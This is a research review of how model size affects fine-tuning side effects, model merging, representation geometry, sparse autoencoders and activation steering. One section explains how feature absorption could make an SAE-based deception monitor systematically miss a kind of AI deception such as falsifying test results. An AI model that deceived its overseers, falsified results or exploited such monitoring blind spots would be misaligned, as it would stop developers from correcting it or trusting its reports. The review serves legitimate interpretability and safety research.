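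In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured a much wider range of behaviors, including knowledge, reasoning, refusals, style and tool use, before and after fine-tuning seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. They found no consistent relation between these changes and model size. Smaller models lost more in some areas, most clearly in citing sources, and to some extent in mathematics and in how fully they answered. But model family often mattered more than size. After training on example legal answers, the Llama and Gemma models scored 36 and 39 percent lower on a measure of verbosity, while the Qwen models scored only 3 percent lower.

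The least encouraging result comes from Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here less than half a percent of the model's size) and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained each model on 1,000 examples of a simple task, such as writing headlines. The table gives each model's average score on six general benchmarks before training and the points it lost. It also gives the results with protection, where the researchers mixed in ordinary web text and added a mild penalty for changing the model's output probabilities.

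| Qwen 2.5 model | General score before | Points lost | Points lost with protection | Gain on new task | Gain with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Without protection, the largest model's final score was slightly below the smallest model's starting score. The loss grew with model size even as a share of the starting score, from 19 to 31 percent, so the larger models' higher starting scores don't explain the trend. Learning more of the new task doesn't explain it either, because the 3-billion-parameter model gained less on that task than the smallest model did and still forgot more.

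### The learning rate as a hidden cause

Riemer et al. and Shenfeld et al. tested overlapping sizes of the same model family on the same six benchmarks, but one group found more forgetting in larger models and the other found no difference. Their new tasks and fine-tuning methods differed, but the most likely reason for the disagreement is the learning rate. Riemer et al. chose one rate in trials on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, while Shenfeld et al. compared the best results from many settings.

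Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how much this choice can matter. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools and compared two settings. With the lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1 point lower on the new task but kept 9.3 points more of its earlier abilities. Results for the 14-billion-parameter model were similar. It forgot severely at aggressive settings and little or nothing at gentler ones that taught the new task about as well.

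A comparison at a single learning rate may therefore mainly reflect how well that rate suits each model size. Thede and colleagues used one configuration for all their models, so their finding of no trend has the same weakness. Shenfeld and colleagues also found no trend, and their result is more trustworthy on this point, though it covers only one task and three model sizes.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting depended mostly on how far fine-tuning had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task. This shift explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in their language models. That could be why size matters so little, since a small and a large model might forget similar amounts if they must change their answers equally far to learn chemistry. The researchers don't know why such a shift damages unrelated abilities, but they name interference and limited capacity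 as possible reasons.

### Does spare capacity explain the conflict?

According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), forgetting becomes unavoidable when a model has little spare capacity. The paper cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A small model trained on a lot of text gets close to that limit and then has to overwrite old information to store anything new.

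To test this, they trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, penalizing changes to their predictions on text the models had generated. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In further tests, models of the same size forgot more the longer they had originally been trained. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started from the same loss, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than size did.

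Spare capacity could explain some of the apparent benefits of size, because larger models are usually trained on fewer tokens per parameter. In the OLMo experiments, every model trained on up to 210 billion tokens, which is about 7,300 per parameter for the 20-million-parameter model and 160 for the 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model's advantage might therefore come from having more unused capacity. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports results that also fit this explanation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot much less than one with half a billion parameters, and forgetting became severe as the fine-tuning data grew, up to 54 million sentence pairs.

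But capacity can't explain what Riemer and colleagues found. If Qwen's developers trained all sizes on similar amounts of text, the 14-billion-parameter model got about a ninth as many training tokens per parameter as the smallest. With more spare capacity, it should have forgotten less, but it lost more than twice as many points. The new data also contained little information. A thousand examples of at most 512 tokens hold about 5 million bits, even at a generous ten bits per token, while the smallest model could store some 3 billion. Storing so little should not have lowered that model's general score by a fifth.

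A more plausible account is that capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, and the training method determines how much more a model forgets. Larger models probably have a lower minimum for the same text. But in ordinary fine-tuning, most forgetting seems to come from the training method. Joshi and colleagues removed nearly all of it in a 14-billion-parameter model by using gentler settings, which would have been impossible if the model had no spare capacity. The minimum for large models remains uncertain because Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million parameters.

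### Combining separately trained models

Model merging is another way to test for interference. Developers fine-tune several copies of one model on different tasks, then combine the weight changes into a single model, for instance by averaging them. If the changes conflict, the merged model should do worse on these tasks than the copies fine-tuned for them.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested merging up to eight specialist models, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. Larger models were easier to merge and could combine more specialists. The four merging methods gave similar results at large sizes, even though some trim the weight changes to reduce conflicts between specialists. This may mean that larger models have fewer conflicts to remove.

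Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured 10,866 merged models built on Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their results closely fit the formula

loss = *L*₀ + *B*/*P*^*β* + *A*/(*P*^*γ* (*k* + *b*))

where *P* is the number of parameters, *k* is the number of specialists, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The last term is the closest to a measure of interference, because it depends on how much the specialists' weight changes differ from one another. The middle term shrinks with model size however many specialists there are.

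Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, but the lower loss of large merged models is mostly not evidence of less interference. The last term shrank only weakly with size, and in some tests it stayed nearly flat. The terms that don't depend on *k* include the original model's loss, which falls with size even without merging.

The specialists were also closely related. They covered five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming, and all learned from solutions written by the same model. Averaging keeps what the specialists have in common, so a merge can succeed because they share features. Combining a warmer tone with stricter refusals would be a harder test of whether larger models keep unrelated changes separate.

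Merging can also blend a fine-tuned model with its original to restore lost abilities. When Thede and colleagues tried this on their medium-sized models, giving more weight to the original reduced forgetting but also removed some of the new legal skill.

### Updating a deployed frontier model

A company updating a frontier model should not rely on the model's size to prevent side effects. The largest model in these fine-tuning studies has 80 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown how forgetting behaves at frontier scale. The evidence also comes mainly from dense models. Mixture-of-experts models might keep different tasks in different experts, but Riemer and colleagues point out developers don't necessarily train the router to prevent interference.

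The largest models may have spare capacity. Counting all experts, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and the smaller V4-Flash on about 113. If total parameters are the right measure of capacity, V4-Flash is closer to its limit, though both are far below the 17,000 tokens per parameter at which Marek and colleagues saw unavoidable forgetting.

Training choices are easier to control. A developer can try several learning rates, mix in text similar to the original training data, and penalize changes in the model's predictions on that text. Those without the original data can have the model generate the text, which worked about as well in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

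Each trial also requires testing the older abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that they could pick the same settings using only three of their nine test categories, because most of the losses rose and fell together. But a short list of tests can still miss a large loss. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter model in Thede and colleagues' study scored slightly higher on general knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16 percent.

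All of these tests measure lost abilities, but fine-tuning can also add behaviors that nobody asked for, as with emergent misalignment and the model that learned Ducky's hostility to friendship. Mixing in older text mainly protects the behaviors that the text calls for. Ordinary web pages seldom require a model to judge whether someone should give up their friends, so mixing them in probably would not have kept the two halves of Ducky's character apart.

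## What the representations of small and large models look like

Fine-tuning experiments show what a model loses, but not whether its features were crowded together to begin with. To study that, researchers record a model's activations as it reads text and look for structure in them, without changing the model. Larger models seem to spread their activations over more directions, though the clearest differences are between very small models and all the others. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* ranks claims about features by strength and puts successfully reading a property from the activations near the bottom, because the property can be present there without the model using it.

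### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number in an activation vector seldom has a clear meaning, because many features contribute to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, ideally with one entry per feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic version, which has two steps:

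*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *x* is the activation vector. Each row of the matrix *E* measures how strongly one dictionary entry is present, and *b* and the ReLU together act as a threshold, as in the toy networks. The result, *f*, lists how active each entry is, and most of its numbers are zero. The second step adds the active entries together. Each column of *D* holds one entry's direction, with length 1, *c* is a fixed offset, and *x̂* is the SAE's copy of *x*. Training adjusts all four to minimize

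loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* × (sum of the numbers in *f*)

The first part of the SAE's training loss measures how far its copy of a vector is from the original. The second part penalizes activity, with a weight *λ* that the researcher chooses, and pushes the SAE to describe each vector with few active entries. Researchers typically aim for 20 to 200 active entries per token, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. To find out what an entry represents, they read the passages that activate it most strongly.

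This loss does not require an entry to match a feature that the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The same model can produce quite different dictionaries. A small dictionary might have a single entry for punctuation. With a larger dictionary, the SAE may replace that entry with one for periods and one for commas, a change researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. One entry was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm, since both entries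 are easy to recognize and together they cover the letter.

Feature absorption is worse, because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. Another dictionary for the same model had an entry that looked like a detector for words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main entry, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount. After the researchers removed this component, switching off the "short" entry no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

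The penalty on activity explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1 whenever the word is "short". If each direction has its own entry, the activities add up to 2 and the penalty is 2*λ*. A single entry that points halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty by 29 percent, as long as the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

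Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy example with four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE merged them in the same way as with "short". Absorption arises because some features imply others and the SAE can reduce its activity by merging them. The four features didn't overlap and left dozens of dimensions unused, so absorption in a dictionary is not evidence of crowding in the model.

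### A larger dictionary is not a larger model

Researchers observe splitting when they enlarge the dictionary and keep the model fixed. The model has the same features, with the same overlaps, whether the dictionary has 4,000 entries or 65,000. So splitting isn't by itself evidence that larger models divide their concepts more finely, and increasing absorption isn't evidence that larger models are more entangled. Dictionary size and model size are easy to confuse because papers use the word "scaling" for increases in either.

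Karvonen and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of dictionary sizes, training more than 200 SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 entries. On Gemma 2 2B, larger dictionaries generally reproduced the activations more accurately, and their entries were easier to interpret. But absorption increased in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reproduce the activations using a small part of its dictionary as well as the whole, so some entries must keep representing broad concepts while others add detail.

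Larger dictionaries also made concepts harder to isolate. One test used a classifier meant to recognize people's professions from the activations, but it had also learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off the 20 entries most related to gender and measured how much the classifier improved at recognizing professions. Most designs did worse on this test as the dictionary grew, even when the researchers varied how many entries they switched off. This is probably because splitting spreads a concept like gender over more entries, so switching off a few no longer removes it. However, dictionaries of all sizes were trained on the same amount of data, and part of the decline may be because the larger ones needed more.

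Dictionary size is also a poor count of a model's features. An accurate count would help to settle whether total interference rises or falls with width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines one reason for the problem, which is that some features may not be single directions. For instance, a model could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE can cover that circle with four entries or with dozens that each cover a short arc, and the loss keeps falling slightly as the arcs get shorter.

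In their theory, training allocates an SAE's *N* entries wherever they reduce the loss most. The theory assumes that the *i*-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+*α*), and that the loss on a curved feature falls as 1/*n*^*β* when *n* entries cover it. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to *N*. If *β* is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)), because additional entries keep going to common curved features instead of rarer ones. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because so many entries went to a single curved feature.

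Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste entries like this, but some of their evidence suggests they don't. When their simulated features varied in strength as well as position, as features in real models seem to, the loss stopped falling after about two entries per dimension. This kind of waste should also produce large groups of nearly parallel entries, but Michaud and colleagues found few when they searched Gemma dictionaries.

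### Inspecting models of different sizes

Two older studies did vary the size of the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on models of several sizes, with up to 16 million entries for GPT-4. With the same number of active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. We would expect this if larger models represent more features. But their activation vectors are also longer and may contain more curved features, so the result doesn't show how fast the number of features grows.

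*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia models suit this comparison because all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. The paper used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a property of the text, such as its language, from only *k* of the model's neurons. If a small *k* is enough, the model represents that property in few neurons.

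On average, the larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per property, but the pattern varied a lot. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron at a certain model size, others split among several more specific neurons, and many hardly changed. Because the model itself grew, this is evidence that properties split with model size.

Sparse probing measures how well features line up with neurons, which is different from how much the features overlap with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that rotating a set of features that are all at right angles can make each neuron respond to several of them, although the features still don't overlap. A larger model could therefore do better on sparse probing with no change in interference, so a better score doesn't establish that the model is less entangled.

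Later work has mostly used sparse probing to evaluate dictionaries. These results are also hard to compare across models, because a low score for separation can mean either that two concepts are entangled or that the model barely represents them. In Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better than other designs at separating gender from profession. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in Pythia-160M, and they suspect that the smaller model represents these concepts too weakly for the test to work.

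### Do activations spread out as models grow?

Researchers can also compare models by the overall shape of their activations instead of by individual features. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between every pair of token activation vectors in a passage. In small models such as GPT-2 and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, the vectors became more alike from layer to layer. In the smallest GPT-2, they ended up pointing in almost the same direction, which the paper calls embedding condensation. This happened less in larger models from the same families, up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

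A controlled experiment tested whether size was the cause by training four small models that differed only in the size of the feed-forward network inside each layer. The models with larger networks condensed less. All four had the same width, so this effect can't come from extra room in the residual stream and must come from what the layers compute.

The main measure also exaggerates the contrast between models. It is a rank correlation between a layer's depth and the average similarity in that layer, so it measures how steadily similarity rises, not how high it gets. A model in which similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.2 can get the same score as one in which it rises to 0.99. A simple average of the similarity over the last few layers showed a weaker version of the same trend.

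Activations can lie in a narrow cone even when their features don't overlap. Suppose two tokens have the activations 10*c* + *a* and 10*c* + *b*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are at right angles and have length 1. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because both contain 10*c*. But the features that distinguish them, *a* and *b*, don't overlap. Subtracting one activation from the other removes the shared part, and researchers usually obtain steering vectors by this kind of subtraction.

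Other measurements fit the idea that size mainly changes the shared part. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) examined twelve models of up to about 8 billion parameters and found that activations pointed less in a common direction as models got larger. The rank correlation was −0.82 with parameter count and −0.88 with width, though the models came from several developers. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that the effective number of dimensions in Llama and Qwen models depended on size. But size made little difference to how evenly the activations spread over those dimensions, or to how much of their variation lay along the most important one. Measures of variation normally leave out whatever all the activations have in common, which may be why these two measures hardly changed.

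Liu and colleagues believe that condensation limits what small models can do, and they tried to prevent it by adding a term to the training loss:

dispersion loss = log Σ exp(−*θ*/(π*τ*))

The sum runs over all pairs of different tokens, *θ* is the angle between their activation vectors, and *τ* controls how strongly the closest pairs dominate. Small angles make the sum larger, so training pushes the vectors apart. Using this term throughout the original training raised the average score on ten language tasks by 1.17 points, or 3.3 percent. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained this way also has fewer side effects when a developer changes one of its behaviors.

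They also found that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's output, didn't prevent condensation. The distilled models they tested had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but their activations looked much like those of ordinary models their own size. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen models that were already trained, so their geometry had little chance to change. Still, companies often make small models this way, and a distilled model may be a poor substitute for its teacher in tests of side effects.

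#### A dividing line between very small and larger models

What the differences between activations represent matters more than how spread out the activations are. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, examined what they represent in the same seven sizes of Pythia and in three other models. Some directions in activation space affect a model's scores for the next token much more than others. Xu checked whether the distances between activations in earlier layers matched the distances along these influential directions better than those along random sets of directions.

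They did in every model, at least in some layers. But in models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this match during training, even as the models improved at prediction. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that had drifted away from the ones used for prediction. The match returned when Xu removed those few directions, so they had only hidden the useful structure.

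This supports the hopeful view of scale, because the narrow models apparently had too few dimensions to keep both kinds of direction in order. But the dividing line is very low. The smaller gpt-oss model has a width of 2,880, so a developer who tests a method on that model and then applies the method to a larger one is above the line both times. The result is a good reason not to draw conclusions about larger models from those with a few hundred million parameters, but it doesn't predict further improvement between 20 billion parameters and a trillion.

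### Do larger models confuse kinds of good?

None of these measurements concerns behaviors that a developer might want to control separately. *Value Entanglement* comes closer, because it compares what models represent internally with how they answer. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney. They made four versions of each, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more. In a second set of 68 sentences, each action took place near an object, such as a watch, with four levels of price. Morality therefore varied independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

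People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05. Many models separated the two less well. An action's morality affected how these models rated grammar and price, but grammar and price had little effect on their moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

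The table shows how strongly moral ratings correlated with the other ratings in four model families. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant (roughly, below 0.24 with 68 sentences). The last column gives results when the prompt told the model to reason step by step before rating.

| Model | Grammar | Price | Price, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
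| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.33 | 0.48 | none |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.57 | none |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 0.67 | none |
| Qwen3 14B | none | 0.76 | none |
| Qwen3 32B | none | 0.34 | none |
| Qwen3 235B | none | 0.53 | none |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.43 | none |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.34 | none |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | none | not reported |

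Across all the models in the study, the confusion was almost uncorrelated with parameter count (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price) and with width (−0.05 and −0.10). If crowding in the residual stream were the main cause, wider models should have shown less of it. The researchers suspect that models learn a partly shared representation because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects. The confusion was already present in models before post-training.

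Comparisons within families are more favorable to large models, at least for price. The smallest Gemma 3 model was by far the most confused in its family, and the largest showed no significant effect. Morality affected the price ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but not those of larger models in the same families, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also didn't affect the price ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. But the Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, and Qwen3 235B was more confused than Qwen3 32B. Some of the large commercial models may reason before they answer, which could account for their better results.

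Step-by-step reasoning made a bigger difference than model size. It eliminated the effect on grammar ratings in all 11 models that had shown it, and the effect on price in 15 of 19. Adding a few example ratings to the prompt mostly made the confusion about grammar worse. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

#### Overlap inside the model and confusion in its answers

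The researchers also looked for the confusion in the activations. They found directions for morality, grammar and price from average activations on contrasting examples, as is done for steering vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a sentence's position along the moral direction correlated with its position along the grammar direction at up to 0.75. When they reversed the moral part of the activations as the model ran, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Two other models also improved, so the overlap contributed to the wrong answers in those models.

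But overlapping representations don't always entangle behavior. A sentence's moral content did not significantly affect how the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models rated its grammar. In all three, it still shifted the sentence's position along the grammar direction, at least in the layer where the grammar and morality directions were most alike. Later layers apparently corrected for the overlap. If larger models are better at such corrections, their behavior could become less entangled while their representations overlap as much as before, and measuring activations alone would not reveal the improvement.

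Reasoning could make the model separate the kinds of good internally, or let it work out the right answer despite the overlap in its representations. The results don't distinguish between the two, because the researchers read the activations on the sentences themselves and measured the effect of reasoning only in the ratings.

### Monitoring frontier models through their features

A company could use features to monitor a model, for example by checking whether a feature for deception becomes active. Absorption makes this risky. A feature that seems to represent deception might stay inactive during a specific kind of deception, such as falsifying test results, because a narrower feature has absorbed it. These errors are systematic, so the monitor could miss the same kind of deception every time.

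This problem may be worse in larger models, even if their own features are better separated, because they seem to need larger dictionaries, and in most designs larger dictionaries have more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoid much of the increase, but Karvonen and colleagues measured this in a model with only 2 billion parameters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, so changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to eliminate it.

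Where labeled examples exist, training a classifier directly on the activations is probably safer. In the first-letter tests, no SAE entry matched such a classifier. SAEs are more useful for finding features nobody has thought to label. A company that relies on an entry should check it against many kinds of labeled examples, and look at the examples it misses as well as those that activate it.

Classifiers can also go wrong when the property they detect overlaps with another. A monitor trained to recognize expensive objects in Qwen 2.5 7B could partly be recognizing virtuous deeds. To check for this, developers can test the monitor the way the value study tested models, on examples in which the two properties vary independently. For instance, they could test a monitor for harmful intent on polite requests with bad aims and rude requests with innocent ones. The test is worth repeating on each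 new model, because a larger one may not separate the two properties any better.

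## Does steering work more or less reliably in larger models

Steering changes a model's activations. To compare its side effects across model sizes, we need to know whether its intended effect is equally strong at each size, because a vector that barely changes a large model's behavior will probably also do little harm. Some studies find that the intended effect shrinks as models grow, and others find that it grows or stays level. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers steered and how they set the steering strength.

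### Building a steering vector from examples

The most common method starts from pairs of examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model on this question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer attached and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activations at one layer each time. The steering vector *v* is the average difference over *N* questions, which leaves out what the two runs share, such as the topic of money:

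*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

Here *a*ᵢ⁺ is the activation with the answer that shows the behavior, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the activation with the other answer. The result, called a difference-of-means vector, is the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second. Researchers then add *αv* to the activation *h* at that layer, at every step of the reply. A positive *α* strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it.

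Averaging works well only if the differences point in similar directions. Suppose each difference has length 1 and two of them have a cosine similarity of *c* on average. With many pairs, the steering vector's length and its average cosine similarity with the individual differences are both about √*c*. If *c* is 0.81, that similarity is 0.9, and the vector describes most examples well. If *c* is 0.04, the similarity is only 0.2, so the vector is nearly at right angles to the difference for a typical question.

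Braun tested this on 36 behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. When a behavior's examples agreed more in direction, steering had a larger effect and pushed the model the wrong way on fewer prompts. Lack of data doesn't explain the failures, because for most behaviors a vector from 150 pairs was almost the same as one from 500 (a cosine similarity above 0.95). Braun concludes that the model doesn't represent some behaviors as a single direction, in which case the vector averaged from the pairs can be stable and still steer poorly.

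Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations were further apart along the vector, relative to their spread. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a similar link in a range of settings, even after controlling for the layer and the dataset. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no link across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.05). Bas and Novak measured the gap between the groups without dividing it by the spread, and a wide gap means little if the groups still overlap. They also scored written replies, while Braun compared the model's scores for two possible answers.

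None of this shows whether examples agree more in larger models. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that behaviors that were easy to steer in one were mostly easy to steer in the other. Steerability therefore seemed to depend more on the behavior and its test questions than on the model.

### Too little and too much strength

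The intended effect grows with steering strength only up to a point. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified language model and proved that as steering strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words related to the intended concept peak at higher strengths than other words, which leaves a useful range between the two peaks, though the position of a peak also depends on the prompt. They saw the same rise and fall in experiments on real models.

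At very high strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. A transformer rescales its activations before choosing a word, so once the steering vector *αv* is much longer than the original activation *h*, almost nothing of *h* remains. At low strengths, the model's loss on ordinary text rises in proportion to *α*², so halving *α* cuts that increase to about a quarter, while the intended effect typically falls by only about half.

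This makes it risky to compare model sizes at a fixed steering strength. For example, a small and a large model might respond identically when the steering vector is the same fraction of their activations' length, but the large model's activations might be twice as long. The same vector would then be half as strong relative to the large model's activations. The large model will look harder to steer at low strengths, but may look easier at strengths above the one that works best in the small model.

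### A smaller effect in larger Llama 2 models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used questions that offered a refusal and a harmful reply as the two answers, and measured how much steering changed the probability of refusing. They tried every layer in each model. The largest effect shrank with size, and they summarized the decline with the formula

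*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42*x*)

where *y* is the largest effect and *x* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. More than nine tenths of the fall comes before 13 billion parameters, and the fivefold increase after that changes almost nothing.

The formula is weak evidence for a scaling law. It has three adjustable constants and the study has only three model sizes, so it could fit all three points even if the true relation had a different shape. It also fails for smaller models. At 1 billion parameters, it gives a change in probability of 1.66, but the largest possible change is 1. The data support only a drop between two neighboring sizes, followed by little change.

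Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. This explanation fits poorly with where the decline occurs. The smallest model has 32 layers, the 13-billion-parameter model has 40, and the largest has 80. If later layers diluted the vector, most of the decline should have come between the two larger models.

### A larger effect in some larger Pythia models

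In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that the effect of steering rose with model size across five Pythia models, which have had no training as assistants. Billa built a vector for each of 23 pairs of simple concepts, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold, and measured how much it raised the probability of the target word.

| Pythia model | Concepts rated steerable, of 23 | Average rise in probability |
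|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 | 0.037 |

Billa describes the average effect as growing 3.4-fold, but this depends entirely on the smallest model. Without it, the table shows no steady growth, and the 410-million-parameter model has as large an effect as the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The number of concepts rated steerable rises more regularly with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the rating doesn't come from steering the models. Billa applied each model's output layer directly to activations from earlier layers, and rated a concept steerable if this produced the right word for more than 10 percent of prompts at some layer. The score from this test predicts steering well in the larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 at 6.9 billion parameters, but only moderately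 in the smallest model, where the correlation is 0.42.

In a related test on Gemma 2 2B, the output layer rarely produced the right word early when the model's final answer was wrong. Part of the rise in Pythia may therefore occur because larger models are more likely to have learned the relevant facts. For example, steering can do little to draw out which continent Japan is in if the model hasn't learned it.

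### How calibration changes the trend

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed that the choice of method can create a trend with model size. They steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. When they added the raw vector at a fixed layer and strength and measured the probability of a target word, the effect grew steadily with size. But the vector's length varied from 12 to 27 percent of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size, so the intervention wasn't equally strong across models.

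They then made the push a fixed fraction *c* of the activation's length:

*h* → *h* + *c*|*h*|*v̂*

where *v̂* is the steering direction with length 1. They also required each vector to favor its own concept over a similar one, such as Paris over Tokyo, and to do so better than random directions. The table shows the percentage of concepts that passed, first with one layer and strength for every model, and then with settings chosen for each model using other concepts.

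| Qwen3 model | Same settings for every model | Settings chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50 | 71 |
| 1.7 billion | 88 | 100 |
| 4 billion | 25 | 79 |
| 8 billion | 50 | 79 |
| 14 billion | 25 | 75 |

The columns use different sets of concepts, so individual numbers aren't directly comparable between them. But within the same family, larger models appear easier to steer with the raw method, harder with shared settings, and neither easier nor harder when each model has suitable settings.

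With settings chosen for each model, the average effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The effect is the change in the log-probability of the target concept relative to the similar one. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about four and a half doublings, so over that range the interval allows for a change between a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 3.3. For comparison, the effect in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 4.9. Wu and colleagues rightly don't claim that size makes no difference, since their test could easily have missed a moderate increase.

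Steering also worked in all five of the largest models tested, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters. The steering effect was 4.5 in Llama 70B, 7.1 in Qwen2.5 72B and 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B, so the differences between model families were larger than any visible effect of size.

### Steering the output language

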